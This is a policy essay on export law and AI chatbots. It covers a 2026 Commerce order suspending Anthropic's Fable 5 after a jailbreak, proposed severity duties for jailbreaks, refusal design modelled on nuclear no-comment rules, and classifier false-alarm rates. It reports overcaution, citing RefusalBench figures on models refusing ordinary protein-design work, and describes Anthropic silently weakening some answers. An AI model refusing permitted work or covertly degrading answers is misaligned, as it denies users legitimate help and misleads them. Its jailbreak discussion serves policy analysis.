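Vetting users makes it less likely that a controlled answer reaches the wrong person, but mistakes will still happen. An engineer in Russia might open an account with an American chatbot, hide their location, ask ordinary-sounding questions and obtain design information for a radar part on a US control list. Nobody would have shipped anything, and nobody at the company would have seen the conversation. Export law puts the duty to get a licence on the exporter, so a regulator would have to work out who the exporter was.

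### Why the developer may count as the exporter

The Law Reform Institute argues in Just Security that when a model's disclosure counts as an export, the company running the model is the exporter. The argument starts from the definitions in BIS's rules for dual-use items and the State Department's rules for weapons, which both define controlled information by what it lets someone design, make or use. Neither definition depends on who produced the information, so a radar schematic has the same status in a chat window as on a photocopy.

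Under BIS's rules, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" sending an item abroad. The State Department's rules don't define "exporter" but use it in much the same sense. The engineer in Russia received the information and so cannot be the exporter. The company decided whether to screen users and which safeguards to install. Its control over any one answer is imperfect, but nobody else in the United States has more.

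Civil liability for export violations is also strict, so the government does not have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the law. Prosecutors did have to prove this about Roth in his criminal case. On the Institute's reading, a company could owe a civil penalty for an answer it never wanted its model to give, even if the user tricked the model into giving it.

The argument works best when one company both builds and runs the model. Anthropic also sells Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where it is less clear who controls the answers customers get. The Institute leaves aside open-weight models, where a developer "determines" only the original release.

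The obvious defence is the published-information exclusion. The Institute accepts that this covers many answers, but not all, for three reasons. First, a model can combine scattered facts, or reason beyond them, to produce controlled information that no single source contains. Second, the State Department recognises fewer ways of making something public than BIS does, so a fact from an open website may be exempt under BIS's rules but controlled under the State Department's. Third, a reply written for one user is not a publication, even if anyone may open an account and ask.

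The point about individual replies matters least. Under it, a developer can't claim that its chatbot publishes everything it writes, but a reply that repeats a published page still contains published information. Most of the argument depends on combining published facts, and there the Institute in effect applies the public-availability rule to the whole answer, as the Haarlem court did in its annulled bird flu ruling. An American court might apply the rule to each fact separately, and many answers assembled from them would then fall outside export control.

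### The tests on four developers' models

To find out whether the problem was real, the Institute worked with a specialist who used to assess for the State Department whether products fell under its weapons rules. They questioned public models from four leading US developers about several categories on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of defence articles. In at least one category, every model gave information that would probably count as controlled technical data. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get past safeguards, so a determined user could probably have obtained more.

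The tests show that models can produce controlled information, but not how often they do. The Institute did not build anything from the answers to check that they were correct. It has not named the categories, to avoid showing others where to look, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The testers also checked whether an answer fell into a legal category, not whether it gave any uplift. The Munitions List covers a great deal of engineering, so some of what the models produced may have been controlled without being much use to anyone.

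The Institute thinks developers have three options, all bad. They could check whether each answer is controlled, but that can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can fake. They could block every subject the control lists touch, including much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing, but American users would then lose a lot of ordinary help while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot carried on without comparable restrictions. Or they could release the model and accept the legal risk.

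In practice, developers combine the last two approaches, blocking the most dangerous subjects and accepting the risk on the rest. The Institute wants the government to make that compromise lawful. It proposes strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies, looser ones for ordinary dual-use information, and some allowance for information that foreign models already provide.

### The order of 12 June 2026

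The Commerce Department's first attempt to apply export law to a deployed model did not concern particular answers. On 2 June 2026 the White House had issued an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders.

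Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), posted the same day, describes an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter as an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

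Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality while people were using the models, so it switched both off for everyone. It had never collected its users' nationalities and could not start sorting people by them in an evening. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Two weeks later Lutnick partly reversed the order, though Fable 5 stayed blocked. A letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex. It also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies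 after block* reported that more than 100 American institutions got access.

The department had thus begun sorting Mythos users by institution instead of nationality. The government therefore knew who would be using Mythos but could not know who would be using Fable, so Mythos came back first even though it had fewer safeguards.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments by Anthropic on which the letter relied:

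- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to tell the government about malicious activity

In the letter, the department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and it gave no criteria for either. Access returned on 1 July. Spencer Fane's lawyers represented a company that had sued over the order, so they had reason to stress how fragile the settlement was, but the reservation they quote is clear.

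### What the government and Anthropic disagreed about

Both sides agree on what set off the order. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and had used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export control as a last resort. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the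 government's assessment of the risks of spreading the model.

Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details of the concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. After reviewing the Amazon report, it ran the same tasks on other models. It found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own smaller models, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

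Anthropic's evidence is better than the government's, because it named the models and the tasks, and the department has published nothing comparable. But Anthropic is an interested party, and its evidence covers only what was in the Amazon report. Officials may have feared that the same method would unlock more than the researchers had tried, and matching one demonstration on weaker models does not rule that out. Anthropic says its testers had not found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, though it expects that somebody eventually will.

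Kessler told the committee that the Commerce Department's risk assessments of models come from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's position is odd, because the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had justified the order. They may, however, have formed that view after 12 June.

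Other explanations circulated. Tech Policy Press mentions a report that officials worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it. Some observers suspected a grudge, since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. No public evidence establishes which explanation is correct.

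### Whether using a model is an export

Most of the legal argument concerned what, if anything, Anthropic had exported. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguished three things the government might be trying to control, and the legal case for controlling each has a different weakness.

| What the government would control | Who needs a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
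| The model's weights | Whoever would give a foreign person the file | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Particular answers | Whoever supplies an answer needed for a listed item | Someone must identify the item and the answer |
| Access to the running model | Whoever lets any foreign person use it | BIS has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export |

Lutnick's letter took the broadest approach by controlling access. Mayer Brown notes that the cloud-computing industry has relied on three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user of Fable sees only a reply, never the weights, design or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not release it.

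The legal grounds in the letter are also an awkward fit. Lutnick relied on a provision of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a BIS rule against exports that may serve military intelligence in particular countries, including Russia and China. The BIS rule might justify keeping Fable from a Russian agency, but it is hard to see how it justifies keeping it from a dentist in Toronto. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the rule against every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) explains that is-informed letters usually concern sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

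In the government's favor, Loveless (2026) points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a powerful AI model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. The Harvard essay suggests another argument based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model, giving a rival access to it may amount to releasing it. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of distillation.

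The Harvard essay's reply to this is persuasive. BIS's deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though engineers can, with much effort, work backwards from it to something like the original source code. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so limiting how much one customer may ask would address it more directly than banning foreigners from asking anything.

Controlling particular answers has a better legal basis, because the user clearly receives them. Definitions shared among governments also support this approach. A SIPRI background paper on AI and export controls explains that technology is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. A general-purpose model is rarely required for any particular item, but a specific answer might be. However, the letter identified no answers or listed items, so the department could not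 easily rely on this theory instead.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress raised these gaps with Lutnick in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic's models, what would lead him to lift the order, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later told the House committee that is-informed letters do not need the interagency review that licences get. His statement addresses BIS's letters but does not explain why the department could skip the steps in the statute.

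### The Legion lawsuit and the law since June

A court nearly had to decide this question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model's outputs were "informational materials", which a separate sanctions statute protects from control.

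Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (31 July 2026) quotes one of its lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The government withdrew before any court could test its theory, so it could use that theory again. It had also withdrawn in the *Progressive* case before an appeals court could rule. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary scheme.

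The written law has moved the other way. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS restricted exports of model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025), the rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and BIS would presume against granting one. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the rule did not cover open-weight models or smaller closed ones. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it never enforced.

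The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the weight control only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The control was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June. It would not have helped him, because Anthropic was not sending the weights anywhere.

The November rule deals with remote access to chips, but it does not require a licence for a conversation with a chatbot. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives a significant volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. A data centre that already does so has 90 days to get a licence. Because BIS attached these conditions to the hardware, which clearly crosses a border, it did not have to claim that logging in to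 a computer is an export.

Congress may give BIS that wider power. The Remote Access Security Act would require a licence before foreign entities could use controlled items through a cloud service, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*), and the Senate sent it to its Banking Committee. The advocacy group FDD Action was still urging passage on 25 June, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power now.

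Passing the bill would not by itself settle who is responsible for a model's answers. It covers remote access to items that are already controlled, and the regulations have had no entry for model weights since November. BIS would still have to list a model or send its developer another letter.

### Duties that depend on how bad the failure is

On one reading, the order of 12 June demanded that safeguards never fail. Somebody found a way past one, and the whole model went offline. Anthropic objected that every safeguard in the industry has some such weakness, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Law Reform Institute, which thinks developers probably are liable as exporters, also concludes that zero failures is unrealistic to require.

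A no-failure rule also changes behaviour in unhelpful ways. To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The report that led to the shutdown came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and was selling the model. The next company to find a flaw may be more reluctant to report it.

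There is still a serious case for strict liability. Some disclosures cannot be reversed, and a developer that is liable only for carelessness has less reason to look for failures nobody has noticed yet. It makes sense for the developer's duty to depend on how much damage a failure could do, which requires some way to measure that damage.

Anthropic proposed one on 30 June, to be worked out with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

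- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond other available tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the result into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

Capability gain is the same idea as uplift, but it is measured for a failure instead of an answer. The proposal doesn't specify how to combine the scores, and the method can change which failure ranks higher. Suppose a reviewer gives each criterion from 0 to 3 points. A trick that everyone online knows, and that gets a model to do what any free tool already does, might score 0, 1, 3 and 3. An obscure method that gives an expert help available nowhere else, against one kind of target, might score 3, 1, 1 and 1. Adding the points ranks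 the harmless trick higher, by 7 to 6. Multiplying them gives 0 and 3, which is the right order. A developer could instead check capability gain first and use the other criteria only when there is some.

On this scale, the June finding would have scored close to zero if Anthropic was right and high if Sacks was. The framework cannot make the two sides agree, but they can use it to identify which experiment to run. Anthropic ran that experiment during the two-and-a-half-week suspension. If the department had asked for it before sending the letter, it would have known whether it was withholding anything that a foreign user could not get from Kimi.

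Severity scores are useful only if they lead to action. Anthropic promised to begin emergency repairs as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and to have a team watching for reports around the clock. A regulator, or a developer drafting its own policy, could go further and attach a duty to each severity level.

| What the failure gives the user | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
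| Nothing beyond other available tools | Record it and fix it in a normal update |
| One harmful ability that other tools lack | Tell the government, fix it by a deadline, and search past conversations for anyone who used it |
| Many harmful abilities, or one disclosure that cannot be undone | Stop answering in that subject until an outside tester confirms the repair |

A developer that did its duty would owe no penalty for the failure itself, but one that knew of a serious failure and left it alone would be fully liable as an exporter. The difference is whether the developer had notice. A confirmed jailbreak report, unlike a general warning about AI risk, gives the developer notice of a particular failure, and its date is easy to prove.

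Even the strictest duty in the table is narrower than the June order. Fable 5 already sends the requests it blocks to a weaker model, so the department could have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity questions there while the company repaired the flaw. Some would still have reached Fable 5, because the flaw was in the classifier that sorts the questions. But biologists, translators and schoolchildren would have kept access to the model, and so would Anthropic's foreign engineers, whom the order locked out during the repair.

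The four criteria come from cybersecurity and need some adjustment elsewhere. A company can often patch a software flaw once it knows about it, so a leaked exploit loses value with time. Information about a pathogen does not lose value this way, and a developer should give breadth less weight there because a single complete answer may be enough to cause harm. Scores in every field also need dates, because several models may be able to do by December what only one could do in June. A failure that justified a suspension when it was found may not justify one six months later.

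The developer should not score jailbreak reports alone. Anthropic may well have judged the seriousness of a flaw in its own product correctly, but nobody outside the company could rely on that judgement until someone else had checked it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests Anthropic's safeguards and could also score jailbreak reports, provided the Commerce Department waits for the score before sending the letter.

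## Refusing without confirming the secret or blocking too much

Refusals can cause problems even when nobody has found a way past the safeguards. If a model discusses a subject freely and then declines one question, the person asking learns which question is sensitive. The developer can hide this by declining more questions, but that turns away more people with innocent reasons to ask. The Energy Department has detailed rules on refusals that reveal what is secret, while AI developers have better data on how often refusals block innocent questions.

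### How the Energy Department avoids confirming secrets

Nuclear secrets sometimes turn up in books, newspapers and websites. Someone with a security clearance can make things worse by reacting to one, much as the government's court filings in 1979 drew attention to the *Progressive* article. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on the classification status or technical accuracy of such published information, even if they only suspect that it is Restricted Data.

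The Department of Energy's *“No Comment” Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that would let an uncleared person locate classified information, or confirm that it is classified or accurate. An employee may collect published articles on a broad subject such as uranium centrifuges, but may not limit the collection to articles that contain secrets, because the selection would show which articles contain them. The employee also may not mark a classified passage in a book. The bulletin advises against wiping a computer on which someone has only read a document containing classified information, since wiping it could draw attention to the document.

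Declining to comment can reveal what is secret. An official who answers nine questions about a weapon and declines the tenth hints that the tenth is sensitive. The bulletin warns about this and suggests a standard reply to any question on a classified subject: "We do not comment on this type of information." But it also lets officials discuss specific facts they know to be unclassified. This weakens the standard reply, because each fact they discuss narrows down what a refusal could mean.

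Classification guides pose the same problem, because an adversary with a complete set would know where to look. The Department of Energy (2022) maintained 128 guides, 88 of which contained a total of 3,374 topics on ordinary national security information alone. Federal rules require agencies to restrict even unclassified guides to people who need them.

Reviewers at other agencies still have to recognise documents that might contain nuclear secrets, and many have never seen a guide. The Department of Energy's public booklet for them, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), lists words, sites and people connected with the nuclear programme. It states that it "will not help you determine what is and what isn't classified", and the department's 2026 web page for the booklet repeats the warning. The words only indicate subjects, so a reviewer who finds "barrier"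 must send the document to the Energy Department if the passage is about uranium production, but not if it is about fences.

According to the booklet, the department would rather receive a hundred needless referrals from reviewers than have one secret released by mistake. That is very cautious, but a needless referral only delays a document until a specialist clears it. If AI developers adopt the same ratio without specialists to review flagged requests, harmless requests will be denied instead of delayed.

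The booklet also shows how to be open about a policy without giving away its details. A developer can publish the subjects its model restricts, with examples of what it will and won't do, and keep the finer rules for its safety classifiers private. Users then know roughly what to expect, and someone looking for the most valuable fact learns little except that the subject is sensitive, which they already knew.

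### What a model's refusal gives away

A model can hide which questions are sensitive only by refusing some harmless ones too. Suppose someone could ask a model twenty similar questions in a restricted subject, and only one has a sensitive answer. If the model answers nineteen and refuses one, the refusal identifies the sensitive question. If it refuses all twenty, someone who knows that one of them is sensitive has a 5% chance of guessing which, but nineteen harmless questions go unanswered.

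A model can reveal as much by explaining a refusal as by staying silent. Saying which detail is dangerous, or why, makes the refusal more helpful to an honest user but also gives everyone else more information. Correcting a user's mistakes in a restricted subject can also reveal information, because the user can infer that whatever the model didn't correct is right. Officials avoid this by not commenting on technical accuracy.

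How much this matters depends on whether the importance of the fact is secret. Governments publish lists of the most dangerous pathogens, so a model that refuses to help grow one of them reveals almost nothing. With nuclear weapon design and unpatched software flaws, knowing where to look can be a large part of the work. Developers should refuse uniformly in those areas, even though this blocks some harmless requests, and be more selective elsewhere.

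A developer could instead hide the refusal. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it told users when its cybersecurity and biology safeguards sent their question to another model. But it also announced that it would not tell users when certain restrictions, linked to the development of competing models, made Fable 5 less effective (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic estimated that these restrictions would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

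Silently weakening answers is a bad way to protect dangerous knowledge, although it hides the line between permitted and restricted information well. An honest chemist may rely on a weakened answer in a laboratory, where a mistake can injure someone. Users who discover the practice will also start to doubt ordinary answers. A fixed, visible refusal protects the secret nearly as well without misleading anyone.

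### Filtering for secrets the company does not know

A company can't write a precise filter for nuclear secrets it isn't allowed to see, and the government, which knows the secrets, can't inspect its users' private conversations. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile, found a way to work together under both restrictions.

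NNSA staff began testing Claude models for nuclear risks in a secure environment in April 2024. After about a year, according to Anthropic, the NNSA gave the company a list of risk indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and Anthropic turned it into a safety classifier.

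To test the classifier without using real conversations, Anthropic started from example prompts supplied by the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. CDO Magazine (2025) gives the number as 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the test. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had detected 94.8% of weapons prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

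These three figures also determine the mix of prompts. If a share *p* of them were worrying, the overall accuracy is 0.948*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 0.962 when *p* is about 0.73. A test of 300 prompts would then have included about 80 harmless ones. No false alarms among 80 is encouraging, but at the usual 95% confidence level the actual rate could still be nearly 4%. Real conversations are also messier than the harmless prompts, which Anthropic describes as clear examples.

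When Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, it soon flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, which were then in the news. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also flagged deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is a fair check that it works outside the laboratory, but openly alarming prompts are the easiest kind to catch, and a patient adversary would avoid them.

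Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the tool as able to tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets. But the tool can classify them only by what they write, so it may miss a spy who asks only about reactors and flag a scientist who asks an unusual question about weapons.

Much like the keyword booklet that other agencies use, the risk indicators point Anthropic to an area without revealing what is secret inside it. This also limits what anyone can verify. Anthropic can't tell whether the 5% of prompts the classifier missed were trivial or the worst of the set, and the NNSA can't see what real users ask. The classifier may also contain some of the government's knowledge, so if it visibly blocked answers, the pattern of blocks might hint at what the NNSA cares about. Users get no such hint when it only flags conversations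 for Anthropic's staff.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, raise a more basic objection to this kind of work in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that AI companies have taken over the public's decision about how much risk is acceptable. They contrast this with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. In Starr's view, experts in a democracy measure the risk and elected institutions decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West also complain that AI companies use terms such as "red-teaming" far more loosely than safety engineers do.

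Their paper came out four months before Anthropic announced the classifier and is mainly about military uses of AI, so it applies only in part. The NNSA has more expertise than any company, and its involvement answers some of their complaint about companies that evaluate their own work. But Anthropic's account gives no limit on acceptable misses to compare with the 94.8% detection rate, and doesn't indicate who would set one.

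### Why most flagged conversations are harmless

The 96% accuracy figure tells a developer little about how the classifier will perform in use. About three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous, whereas almost no real conversations are. Take an illustrative case, with round numbers chosen for the arithmetic:

- A model has 10 million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous.
- The classifier detects 95% of dangerous conversations, so it catches 95 and misses 5.
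- It wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,999,900, which makes 99,999 false alarms.

Only about one flagged conversation in a thousand is dangerous. Spending five minutes on each flagged conversation would take one person more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

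For half of the flagged conversations to be dangerous, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. To show that its rate was that low, a developer would need roughly 300,000 harmless test conversations without a single false alarm. Eighty prompts are far too few, so developers should measure false alarms on very large samples of ordinary traffic, which they have plenty of.

Adding a second check helps much more than slightly improving the first. If a second system clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real cases, the developer is left with about 1,000 harmless conversations and 90 dangerous ones. About one in twelve is then dangerous, and a small team can read them all. This assumes that the two systems make different mistakes. In the Middle East case they did, because Anthropic's summariser had context the classifier lacked, but two systems trained on the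 same examples might make the same mistakes.

Making the classifier more sensitive can also cause more false alarms. If detection rose from 95% to 99% but false alarms rose from 1% to 5%, the developer would catch four more dangerous conversations and interrupt about 400,000 more harmless ones, or 100,000 for each extra catch. That might be worth it if the four conversations could lead to an epidemic, but clearly not if they concerned facts in a library book.

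### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic knowingly accepted some overblocking when it gave Fable 5 an unusually wide safety margin. In its launch announcement, it admitted that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, the launch met a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity would go to an older model.

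The margin catches harmful requests that look almost innocent, and it also limits the damage from attacks. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary gets answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway, so many small failures do no damage. Anthropic classed the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as failures of this kind, including the one that prompted the government's order of 12 June.

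In August, Anthropic gave its reasons for the biology margin. It judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, and it didn't yet have a classifier precise enough to separate such a user from a student. Waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. A broad classifier let translators and programmers use Fable 5 at once, but it also blocked legitimate requests from biologists.

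To narrow the margin, Anthropic rewrote the rules its classifier learns from, described harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. It acknowledged that even then Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", and has since offered life scientists trusted access to address this.

A wide margin is defensible as a temporary measure, because Anthropic was able to loosen its rules within two months, whereas nobody can take back a dangerous answer. But the approach relies on the developer to keep loosening the rules. Only the people affected see a classifier's false alarms, while a single publicised failure can take a model offline. Margins therefore need expiry dates as much as prohibitions do.

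### How often models refuse harmless biology

Outside researchers have begun to measure over-refusal in the life sciences. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 141 protein-design prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set request the same kind of work, first on an ordinary human protein, then on a target from a more dangerous germ, and then on one from an organism or toxin under the tightest controls. Because the task is the same, a model that refuses the third prompt but not the first is responding to the biology. The researchers gave each prompt to 19 models five times in May 2026, and a panel of three other AI models classified most of the answers.

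| Model | Refused, ordinary human protein | Refused, more dangerous germ | Refused, tightly controlled target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The most useful result is that Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many prompts about ordinary proteins as Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 already refused every prompt in the third group, so the newer version had no room to improve there. On these prompts, the stricter version blocked more legitimate work without detecting more dangerous work. Refusals also depended heavily on the task. The four Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of an ordinary protein and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme.

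Weidener and colleagues score each model with Youden's J, which is its refusal rate on tightly controlled proteins minus its rate on ordinary ones. A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that refuses nothing, so a high refusal rate does not prove that a model is safe. Opus 4.7 refused 100% of the tightly controlled proteins and 76.6% of the ordinary ones, which gives it a score of 0.234, down from 0.671 for Opus 4.5. Grok 4.20 has the best score, 0.787, although it ranks only seventh by total refusals.

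One weakness of the score is that it counts every refusal in the third group as correct. Some of those prompts ask for a protein that sticks to a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of an antidote, and a model that helped would lose points. The researchers also wrote 15 plainly harmful prompts that any careful model should refuse. All four Claude models and GPT-5.5 refused them every time, while Mistral Large 3 and two other models refused about 1% of the time. So a low refusal rate on ordinary biology can reflect good judgment, as with Grok 4.20, which also refused all 15, or it can reflect a lack of almost any safeguards.

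All five researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and write as people whose automated research stops when a model refuses. Their results also predate Fable 5 and GPT-6. But their complaint about automated research is sound. If a project needs five steps and the model independently refuses each step 10% of the time, only 59% of attempts will finish. Refusals that a person could get around by rephrasing a question can end an automated project.

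The researchers also found that 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals gave only a bare reference to safety policy. They think this suggests a filter with a few stock replies rather than a model weighing each request. A biologist will find such a reply frustrating, but it is close to the Energy Department's standard sentence and reveals as little.

### Four ways to respond to a doubtful question

Refusing is one of several responses open to a developer once its safeguards pick out a question.

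| Response | What the asker can infer | What an innocent asker loses | What a dangerous asker still gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Where the line is, unless similar questions get the same reply | The whole answer | Nothing from this model |
| Answer in general terms | Which detail matters, if only that one is missing | The detail | An overview |
| Send to a weaker model | That a classifier fired, if the model announces it | Some quality | Whatever the weaker model can do |
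| Flag for review | Nothing | Some privacy | The full answer, until someone acts |

The nuclear rules offer a good precedent for answering in general terms. Officials presume that general descriptions of how nuclear material is made are open and that details of the critical steps are secret. They also presume that the approximate size of a US nuclear test is open when they give it as a range, such as 20 to 150 kilotons. They can use the same kind of range for every test, so it doesn't single one out. A model should likewise keep its whole answer at one level of detail, because being precise about five steps and vague about the sixth would show which step it is withholding.

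Models already often give partial answers. Weidener and colleagues classified 15.8% of all responses as partial, and nine of the 18 most advanced models regularly hedged but still helped with the most tightly controlled targets. That label means only that the model left out something substantive. A model could leave out a harmless step, keep the dangerous one and add a warning, so a developer that relies on general answers needs specialists to read samples of them.

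False alarms do much less harm when the question goes to a weaker model instead of being refused. In the illustrative case, about 100,000 people would get a somewhat worse answer instead of none, and an automated project could carry on. This is why Anthropic could set such a wide margin for Fable 5. The method depends on the second model being weak enough to be safe, and that model keeps improving. Blocked cybersecurity questions went to Claude Opus 4.8 in June, and blocked biology questions went to Opus 5 by August. Each time a developer changes the second model, it should test the new one in the restricted subject. It should also check that the new model answers harmless questions, since Opus 4.7 refused most harmless protein-design requests by itself.

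Flagging works best when harm builds up over many conversations and no single answer matters much. It gives the user no clue, and the second check can remove most false alarms before a person reads anything. It is a poor defence against an answer that is dangerous by itself, because the review starts after the user has read it.

A developer can give the same refusal to every detailed question about nuclear weapons, answer general questions about reactors, medicine and policy normally, and flag the worst conversations. In biology, it makes more sense to send doubtful questions to a weaker model and refuse outright only the few requests that no legitimate user would make without trusted access.

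Both policies need an exception for emergencies. The no-comment bulletin allows the Energy Department to discuss classified information in the open literature when safety, public health or the environment requires it. A parent whose child has swallowed something toxic, or a nurse treating someone exposed to a nerve agent, needs information on symptoms and treatment immediately. A model can provide it without explaining how to make the poison, and developers should train its safety classifier on many such questions.

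## Letting people challenge a restriction

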